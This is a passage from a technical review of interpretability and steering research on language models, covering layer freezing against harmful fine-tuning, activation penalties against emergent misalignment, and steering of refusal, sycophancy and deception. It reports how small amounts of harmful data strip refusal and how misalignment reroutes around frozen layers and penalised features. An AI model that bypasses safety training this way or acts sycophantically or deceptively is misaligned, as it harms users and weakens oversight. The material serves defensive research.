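| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30 or higher in all three |

Freezing the lowest six layers did not move the transition, but once the frozen region covered layer 15, the transition moved to layer 27 or 28. It had to move above the frozen region, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and copying the original state into them has no effect. That doesn't determine how far above it moves. In Llama, the new transition was about ten layers above the top of the frozen region, whereas in the other five models it was usually two to four, and up to nine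 in one Qwen run.

The invented model from the section on patching shows how a freeze can fail in this way. Its refusal score starts at +5, and fine-tuning lowers it by 2 at each of layers 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, so the final score is −5 and the transition is at layer 14. Suppose the engineer freezes layers 0 to 14. If layers 18 and 22 each still lowered the score by 2, it would end at +1 and the model would still refuse. But training can change those two layers more than it did before. If it continues until each lowers the score by 4, the final score is −3 and the model complies. Restoring the original state at layer 14 now has no effect, and restoring it at layer 18 raises the score to +1, so the transition has moved to layer 18.

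The weight updates in Llama are consistent with this account. As the frozen region grew, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its unrestricted value, but the average update to each matrix that could still change rose to 157% of its unrestricted value. Before the freeze, the upper layers' updates did not remove refusal when those layers received the original state, but afterwards they removed it on their own.

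Patching in the other direction supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues copied the state of the restricted Llama into the original one at layers 28, 30 and 31, and refusal fell from at least 93% to zero. Refusal stayed at 70% or higher when the states came from a harmlessly fine-tuned model, so the loss of refusal came from something specific to the harmful fine-tune, not just from copying in another model's state.

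Freezing even more of the network gave mixed results. With only the last one or two layers left to train, refusal still fell to 13% or lower in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, although Qwen's answers were almost never unsafe. The two OLMo models kept more of their refusal behaviour. With one trainable layer, refusal was 66% to 73% in the smaller model and 90% to 96% in the larger one. But when only the bottom four layers were trainable, refusal fell to 32% or lower in all six models and most of the answers were unsafe. Freezing a band of layers in the middle of the network therefore doesn't reliably protect refusal against harmful data, even if the band was located carefully.

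### When a freeze is worth using

Freezing worked much better when there were few harmful examples. With five harmful examples, Llama's refusal rate was 91% to 96% with layers 0 to 17 frozen, 16% to 24% with the same number of layers frozen at the top, and at most 5% with nothing frozen. The protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B stayed close to its original refusal rate with 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of theirs. In Yi, freezing the matched control layers protected refusal almost as well, so the choice of layers made little difference. The effect of freezing can't be judged in OLMo-2-13B because small numbers of harmful examples didn't remove its refusal even with nothing frozen.

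For a company that fine-tunes models for customers, mixed data are the more realistic case. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples with different proportions of harmful ones:

| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, top frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, the frozen model also learned the intended task. Its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 when nothing was frozen. At 15%, most explicit refusals had gone, but freezing still lowered the unsafe rate from 82–98% to 42–66%.

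Localisation can help choose which layers to freeze. Freezing the layers below the transition depth protected the behaviour clearly better than freezing an equal number at the top, with almost no loss in task performance. This protection is suitable when a customer's data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but not when someone can choose the proportion of harmful examples.

It is unclear whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the data sets the limit, because every mixture contained 100 examples and the two rose together. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the defence held with 50 malicious examples at about 5% of the data. This suggests that the share matters, but they used different models and a different training method. An engineer would have to find the limit for her own model by adding known harmful examples to a trial run.

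### Penalising features during training

A frozen layer keeps its weights, but the engineer cares more about what the model computes. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) constrained the activations instead, aiming to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on narrow sets of bad advice without causing emergent misalignment.

They described the model's state at layer 20 with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features chosen from tens of thousands. They then selected 20 of these features in three steps:

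1. Compare the original model with a misaligned fine-tune on 44 prompts, and keep the features whose average activation rose or fell most.
2. Steer with each feature. A useful one should make the original model more misaligned and, with the sign reversed, make the fine-tuned model less so.
3. Rank the remaining features by their strongest effect while the share of incoherent answers stays within a fixed limit.

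During a new fine-tune, the method runs a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and penalises the selected features for moving in the harmful direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{orig}} - z_k)^2\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $K^+$ contains the features that rose in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ the ones that fell. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 1.0 in the original model, a rise to 1.4 adds 0.16 to the penalty and a fall to 0.5 adds nothing. The penalty doesn't restrict changes to the weights as long as the features in $K^+$ don't rise above their original activations and those in $K^-$ don't fall below theirs.

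After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, compared with none in the original model. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times stronger reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The features also transferred to other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of training data, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4% in relative terms. This is a demanding test because the intended task was to give bad advice in one subject, so the method had to preserve that behaviour while preventing broader misalignment.

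The controls support the choice of features. Penalising random features, or the ones that had changed most, gave a smaller reduction or none. This matches the earlier finding that the amount of change is a poor guide to what matters. The choice of layer has less support. Ustaomeroglu and Qu picked a middle layer, layer 20, in advance, partly because other researchers had found middle layers useful for steering. They report that the same penalty was much weaker at the final layer, which rules out one alternative but doesn't show that layer 20 is better than its neighbours.

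Freezing the layers above the constraint improved the method. The penalty at layer 20 sends no gradient to those layers, so they can adapt to the bad advice without restriction and get around the constraint. To prevent this, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its original level even with strong penalties.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

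These results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They considered three explanations: the features might have changed their meaning, the layers above 20 might have learned to work around the constraint, or the model might have found other directions at or below layer 20.

Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so it doesn't require changes in those layers. They then ran the original model alongside the one whose misalignment had returned. At each token of the answer, they replaced the second model's state at layer 20 with the original's, which eliminated misalignment without making the answers less coherent. The layers above 20 could therefore behave normally when they received a normal state. The researchers' patches at the prompt tokens, described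 earlier, also pointed to lower layers but are weaker evidence.

As with transition depth, the layer-20 patch shows that the problem was already in the residual stream by that layer, but not that layer 20 caused it. The best evidence for new directions is that a repeated search found more features at layer 20 that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during longer training. The evidence against a change of meaning is weaker, because it is mainly that the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which it could do even if some features had come to affect behaviour differently.

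Neither constraint prevented the change, which moved to higher layers in Lee and colleagues' frozen models and to other directions at the same layer or below in these penalised ones. Each constraint covered only the layers or directions that one fine-tune had used, and further training on the same data used others.

### Constraining activations, gradients or finished weights

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared constraints applied during training with edits made afterwards, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a careful one. The differences in the model's internal states between the two cases gave a small set of directions associated with a reckless speaker.

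Removing those directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients also had no effect, as the rate was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it. Three different edits to the finished weights also failed. In the clearest case, about 97% of the misalignment signal formed again in the directions the edit had cleared.

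Constraining the gradients could fail because training can still change the input to the constrained weights. For an input $x$, the output of a matrix $W$ along a direction $d$ is $d \cdot Wx$. Keeping $W$ from changing along $d$ fixes $d^\top W$, but not $x$. If training changes an earlier layer so that $x$ becomes more closely aligned with $d^\top W$, the output along $d$ will grow. Freezing a band of layers in the middle of the network has the same weakness. Li and colleagues freeze layers 6 to 12, but layers 0 to 5 can still change what reaches them. Freezing every layer up to a given depth avoids this problem, though the layers above can still override the result.

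Nadaf tested only one model. Preventing the broad misalignment also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tune was meant to teach, so the projection may have worked partly by stopping the model from learning. That makes it less useful than a penalty that leaves the intended task largely intact. The experiment still shows that constraining weights and constraining activations can have opposite results, even when both target the same directions.

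Lee and colleagues found that a low-rank repair of the weight update worked under their first settings but failed against an informed adversary, which is another reason to doubt repairs made after training.

### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

If later training removes an edited behaviour, it may have done so by undoing the edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, using five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built steering into the weights by changing how strongly each layer writes along a chosen direction. One edit suppressed refusal and another shortened answers. They then gave the edited models ordinary further training that could change all the weights.

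The refusal edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions raised it back to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained a refusal. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rate was 7%. By the researchers' measure, the edit lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that one method preserves edits better than the other. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how directly each rewarded refusing. The edit for shorter answers, which rarely conflicted with the data, kept 73% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and all of it after reinforcement learning.

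The models behind this average differ widely. In SOLAR, the edit still had some effect after fine-tuning. The edited model refused 62% of the harmful prompts, compared with 79% for an unedited SOLAR given the same fine-tuning. SOLAR originally refused 60%, so comparing the edited model only with the original would make the recovery look complete.

To measure how much of the edit the later training had undone, the researchers compared the edit $E$ with the later update $U$:

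$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle_F}{\|E\|_F^2}.$$

The inner product $\langle U,E\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results. If training exactly undoes the edit, then $U=-E$ and the reversal is 1. If the update is large but unrelated to the edit, the reversal is 0. The reversal never exceeded 0.0079 across all 20 runs, so training undid less than 1% of the edit, even in models that had recovered most of their refusals.

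An engineer who compared checkpoints would therefore find the edit almost intact and might wrongly conclude that it still worked, so the behaviour needs to be tested again after every fine-tune. The behaviour that returned in this experiment was refusal, which is reassuring, but an edit that added a safeguard could also fade without showing up in a checkpoint comparison if later data worked against it.

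Glass and colleagues conclude that the models regained refusal through routes that avoid the edit, though they did not identify any such routes. The models may instead still be using the edited direction. Training changed the weights along that direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one, and even a small change there could have a large effect if it responds to something that most harmful prompts share. Applying the same edit again after fine-tuning would help to separate these explanations. If refusal disappeared again, the model would still be using the edited direction, and if refusal stayed, the model would have another way to refuse.

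## Choosing a layer for steering

Glass and colleagues built steering into a model's weights, where later training could work around it. Steering that runs alongside the model doesn't change the weights, so an engineer can switch it off or move it to another layer without retraining. She still has to choose a layer, and the one where a behaviour is easiest to detect may not be the one where she can change it.

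### Adding a vector and removing a direction

A common recipe starts from $N$ pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without. The experimenter averages the difference between their activations at layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,\ell}^{+} - h_{i,\ell}^{-}\right).$$

While the model runs, she adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at chosen tokens:

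$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. To remove a direction instead, she takes a vector $r$ of length 1 and subtracts whatever the stream contains along it:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - (r \cdot h_\ell)\,r.$$

Addition shifts every token by the same amount, while removal changes each token by its own component along the direction. If two tokens have components of 3 and 1 along $r$, removal takes both to 0, whereas subtracting $3r$ takes them to 0 and −2. Removal has no effect at a layer where the stream doesn't yet contain the direction, and later layers can write the direction again unless the experimenter removes it there too.

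### Why strength has to be scaled

To compare layers fairly, an experimenter has to allow for the growth of the residual stream with depth. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the stream's average unsteered length $n_\ell$:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v_\ell\|}{n_\ell}.$$

A vector of length 5 has relative size $\eta = 0.20$ where the stream has length 25, but only 0.05 where it has length 100. Each attention and MLP part rescales the stream before using it, so the vector's effect on later layers depends on its relative size.

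*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a different unit, in which a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. If the gap between those averages is 2% of the stream's length at layer 5 and 20% at layer 15, a coefficient of 1 gives a push that is ten times larger at layer 15, relative to the stream's length. Using the same $\eta$ at both layers would remove that difference, but might push layer 5 far outside its normal range. Either unit therefore still requires a sweep of strengths at every layer, but reporting $\eta$ makes the results easier to compare.

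### Finished models and fine-tuned changes

Some of the steering experiments in earlier sections examined changes from fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, for example, found their features by comparing a misaligned fine-tune with its original model. The studies below each use a single checkpoint of a finished model, usually contrasting prompts or answers, so they can show where a behaviour responds to an intervention but not which layers fine-tuning changed.

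A chat model's behaviour may predate its chat training. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and finds that a late layer already favoured minus signs in the base model, so restoring that layer's base weights would not remove the behaviour.

### Sign errors in five models

That study is about a narrow failure in multi-step mathematics, where a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign. The researchers collected these errors from five models on two tasks, determinants of 4-by-4 matrices and integration by parts.

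They replayed each solution as the model had written it and stopped just before the sign. At every layer, they decoded the residual stream into token scores and subtracted the other sign's score from the written sign's score. In most cases, this difference was largest in the last quarter of the network. They also measured how much each layer's MLP added to the difference, and picked out a few late layers in each model, such as layers 77 and 79 of 80 in Llama.

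They steered the model by subtracting a "minus" direction at those layers, then checked whether it now preferred a plus. The table gives results for the largest of three steering strengths.

| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Minus signs flipped, determinants | Minus signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
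| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

A random direction of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923, so the effect in the first four models is specific to the minus direction. Phi had the most consistently late peaks and barely responded. The researchers had predicted this before they scored the held-out cases.

Part of their explanation is redundancy. If steering misses some of the layers that write the sign, the layers it missed can compensate. Removing the sign direction from one layer at a time had almost no effect, except at Llama's final layers. Removing it from five layers together lowered the lead on determinants by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen, more than for any of 40 random sets of five layers.

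Qwen also has layers that oppose each other. Layers 75 and 78 push towards minus regardless of which sign is correct, and layer 77 pushes back, most strongly when the model goes on to write a plus. The final sign depends on the balance between them, but the steering targets only one side. That could explain why Qwen responds less to steering than most of the other models, though the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for redundancy.

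Neither explanation fully accounts for Phi. Its late MLP contributions are spread over about 15 layers, but disabling the 15 largest contributors together lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a typical lead of 17.8. If those layers had jointly produced the sign, disabling them should have lowered the lead far more. Other layers may have compensated, or the measurement may have attributed the sign to layers that were not its main source.

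The study calls Phi the best-localised model because its peaks are consistently late. But Phi is poorly localised in another sense, because its contributions are not concentrated in a few layers. An engineer who had looked at their spread would have had some warning before choosing a layer to steer. The study also proposes that layers with a fixed preference for minus are easier to steer than layers that amplify an already chosen sign. Its own results fit this poorly, since Llama's last layer is the clearest amplifier and Qwen's layers have the clearest fixed preference, yet Llama was easier to steer on both tasks.

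The subtraction that successfully steered Llama also reversed 95% of correctly written minus signs on determinants and all 24 on integration. It was not a repair, because the researchers had found a direction for minus signs rather than for mistakes.

### Forecasting a layer's response with a small trial

An engineer may be able to predict the effect of steering without running the full sweep. Jing and colleagues compared two kinds of evidence for this, using 3,000 items from public question sets. For each item, they built steering directions at two layers of a small Qwen model. They measured how far steering moved the log-probability margin between the desired answer and an alternative, and how far it moved the margins on related and general-ability questions.

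Their static localisation features describe the activations before any steering, such as how well a direction separates the two kinds of statement. The alternative is a steering trial at a strength of 0.1 in both directions. The outcomes to be predicted come only from strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, so no measurement serves as both trial and outcome. The statements used to build the directions are separate from the test questions. All results from one item are kept together when the data is split into training and test sets, and stricter versions also keep together all results from one dataset or subject area.

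The table shows the AUROC of a forecaster's predictions for each outcome on a subset of 500 items. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The baseline uses the unsteered margins, descriptions of the items, the layer and the type of direction.

| Outcome | Baseline | With static localisation | With the trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | .663 | .678 | .798 |
| Damage to related knowledge | .577 | .568 | .840 |
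| Damage to general ability | .537 | .535 | .822 |
| Intended effect without damage | .670 | .670 | .783 |

Static localisation added at most .015, and the trial added far more. The pattern was similar in two other small models.

The trial and the outcome it forecasts use the same item, direction, layer and test questions, and differ only in strength. If a trial at strength 0.1 moves the margin by 0.08, a proportional response at 0.25 would be 0.20, which is above the threshold of 0.175 that counts as an effect in the main study. The forecast is therefore mostly an extrapolation from weak steering to stronger steering, and it would be surprising if it did not predict the outcome better than a description of the unsteered model. It is still useful for deciding whether to steer and how strongly. In a test on 100 items, a rule based on these forecasts reduced damage to related knowledge from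 6.0% to 1.8% of cases when suppressing an answer, compared with always using one tuned strength, and needed fewer than three steered runs per case instead of 26.

Jing and colleagues tested only two layers per model. In the main study, they chose those layers because steering there strongly moved the margins on a subset of the items. Their results therefore show that a trial can forecast what happens at a given layer, but not that comparing trials across the whole network would find the best layer. They also measured outcomes as margins between fixed answers. When the models wrote freely, steering did not reliably correct wrong answers.

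### A decision can be readable before it is steerable

*Human Interventions as Labels* compares reading and steering across the layers of the same models. Each model plays an agent that receives a short request and sees three items. It must either act on one or ask a question, and the failure is asking when only one item fits the request. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe on the last prompt token to predict whether the model would ask. They then set the stream's component along the probe's direction $d$ to a chosen value $c$:

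$$h' = h + (c - d \cdot h)\,d.$$

Removal is the special case $c = 0$. Here $c$ was either a value typical of cases in which the model acted, or a value past that by the full gap between the two groups.

In five models, steering at the best layer with the stronger setting turned 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions. The best layers were between 55% and 81% of the way up the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, steering changed none of the decisions at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. In all five models, the probes could predict the decision from layers well below the depth at which steering began to work.

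An early probe may predict the model's decision from features of the prompt before the model has computed that decision. A classifier given only such features, such as the prompt's words and the position of the right item, predicted Qwen's decision with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. Steering also changed only one token position. If the relevant information had not yet reached that position, attention in later layers could bring it in from other tokens and override the change.

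The strength of the push could explain another part of the delay. That strength depended on the gap between asking and acting, which may be small in early layers, and the researchers did not record how far each push moved the stream. The milder setting, which moved the component only to the acting group's average, flipped 12% to 20% of decisions in four models and 75% in Phi-4. The researchers tested random directions only at this milder setting, which moved the stream very little along them, so the control doesn't show what an equally large random push would do.

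A separate probe shows more clearly that readable information can be irrelevant to a decision. In four of the models, the residual stream correctly indicated that the request was unambiguous even when the model asked for clarification. Changing that signal in two of them altered at most 1 of 74 decisions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma.

They also used the steerable layers to choose where to train. In Qwen, training LoRA only in layers 24 to 31 met all their criteria, while training it in every layer made the model ask too few legitimate questions. In three other models, training every layer worked better, and in Phi-4 the result varied between runs. So although good layers for steering overlapped with good layers for single-layer training in emergent misalignment, as noted earlier, that overlap is not dependable.

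### Choosing detection and steering layers separately

Bajwa and Poesio chose layers for detection and steering separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose a detection layer by how well a probe separated examples with and without a behaviour. They chose five adjacent steering layers by how much adding the vector changed the model's answer to a question about a transcript, such as whether the assistant in it was deceptive.

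| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the steering layers are well below the detection layer, the reverse of the order in the agent study. This could be because different tokens were steered in the two experiments. Bajwa and Poesio steered the tokens of the transcript but not the question that followed, so the change could reach the answer only through attention in higher layers. Steering at a low layer leaves more of those layers to carry the change. In the agent study, the steered token was the one from which the model was about to answer, where a change in a late layer can affect the output directly. The best layer therefore depends on which tokens the engineer plans to steer.

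The choice of layer also depends on what the researcher wants to change. Steering at the layers Bajwa and Poesio chose moved the model's judgement of transcripts, but mostly had little effect on the text it wrote on held-out data. One sycophancy vector did raise the text's rated sycophancy from about 1 to more than 9 out of 10, but at that strength the model's judgement moved the wrong way and coherence fell sharply. Choosing layers by their effect on the model's judgement is therefore a poor way to find layers that control what it writes.

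Steering only at the best detection layer may not reveal whether another layer would work better. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models at the layer where a probe best detected wrong answers to trivia questions, and corrected none of them. They tried only that layer and one token position, so another site might have worked. Trivia questions are also a harsh test of any layer, because steering a model towards truth can't make it produce an answer it never learned.

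The best places to read and to steer a behaviour matched more closely in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026). A sycophantic switch from a correct to an incorrect answer could be read from the residual stream and the MLPs, but most clearly from the attention activations. Steering also worked best on the attention activations, in a few heads in the middle layers.

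### One matrix for sycophancy

The most favourable result for a narrow target comes from Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*. In ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël traces sycophancy to one MLP weight matrix in one layer. The method relies on the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

ordered by their size $\sigma_i$. Noël shrinks the dominant part of the matrix. In the simplest case, with a single dominant direction and a reduction by a fraction $c$, the output for an input $x$ changes by $-c\,\sigma_1 (v_1 \cdot x)\,u_1$. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, this is steering along $u_1$ with a strength that depends on the input, built permanently into the weights.

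Shrinking this part steadily reduced sycophancy, by 31 to 77 percentage points according to the companion paper, Noël's *Belief Without Justification*. Strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. General damage might make a model guess more, which could explain a modest fall. But if each question had two options, guessing could not explain the largest fall, because it would leave sycophancy near 50%, and a 77-point drop leaves it at 23% or less.

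Hase and colleagues' objection to localisation applies less directly here, because the method chooses a layer by looking for the part it will edit. Noël picks the layer from the weights alone, using a score for how far the dominant part stands out, and then edits that part. The selection doesn't use the model's behaviour, so the agreement between the score and the edit's success is not circular. But it is less surprising than agreement between an edit and an unrelated measurement such as causal tracing, because the score is higher at layers where this particular edit has a prominent target. The evidence that the layer carries sycophancy is the edit's success, so it needs a comparison with the same edit at other layers.

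The eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, is a better test of the score. Its weights had no comparable dominant part, so Noël predicted that editing one layer would fail, and it did. A score that shows when not to attempt a local edit would be useful, but one failed edit is weak evidence that this score can do that.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey instead links sycophancy to a small set of attention heads that signal when a statement is false. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and barely changed factual accuracy. The two findings are compatible if the heads make the model more likely to disagree and the MLP makes it more likely to agree, since changing either would then affect sycophancy. The same behaviour could then be steered from several places, and side effects would be a good reason to prefer one of them.

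### Capability costs

Raj measured the benefits and drawbacks of steering for seven behaviours in four chat models. He chose each layer only by how much steering there changed the behaviour. The chosen layers were roughly 35% to 52% of the way up the two Llama models and Mistral, and 63% to 70% of the way up Qwen2.5-7B. With the layer fixed, he looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit.

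On new questions, the selected settings raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, almost the same as the 0.125 on the questions used for selection. The limits on capability loss were less reliable. When the limit was one percentage point, only 9 of 24 selected settings passed both the behaviour and capability tests on new data. When it was three points, 40 of 55 passed. The three-point settings also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the limit didn't cover, by an average of 10 points, although most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

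Raj measured these side effects only at the layer he had already chosen, which may not be the best layer once they are taken into account. Suppose that steering at layer 14 can raise a behaviour by .20 but lowers accuracy by six points, and that the largest gain there is .08 if accuracy may fall by at most three points. Steering at layer 17 can raise the behaviour by only .15, but lowers accuracy by two points. Choosing the layer with the largest gain and then reducing the strength to meet the three-point limit selects layer 14 and gives a gain of .08. Choosing the layer and strength together under the same limit selects layer 17 and gives .15, so the two-stage procedure has a regret of .07.

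There is some evidence that the side effects of steering vary with depth. Raj steered one behaviour at a time at seven depths, with $\eta$ fixed at 0.20, and measured the change in the other six behaviours. The average change was about 0.036 near 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. That peak is close to the best steering layers in three of the four models, so the layers where steering best controls one behaviour may also be where it disturbs others the most.

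Jing and colleagues found a similar trade-off between their two layers. Their best direction at layer 7 had the intended effect in 13.1% of cases and damaged general ability in 9.0%. For the same type of direction at layer 11, the figures were 10.2% and 7.2%. Random directions also did less damage at layer 11. The main study used the same absolute strengths at both layers, so if the residual stream had a larger norm at layer 11, that layer seemed safer partly because the steering was weaker relative to the stream.

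Testing capability at every layer takes far more compute than testing behaviour. Raj considered nine layers and eight non-zero strengths for each behaviour, and his three benchmarks had 4,418 selection questions. Testing every combination would require about 318,000 answers per behaviour, compared with about 35,000 at one layer. An engineer could instead measure capability only at the three layers with the largest effects on behaviour, which would require about 106,000 answers.
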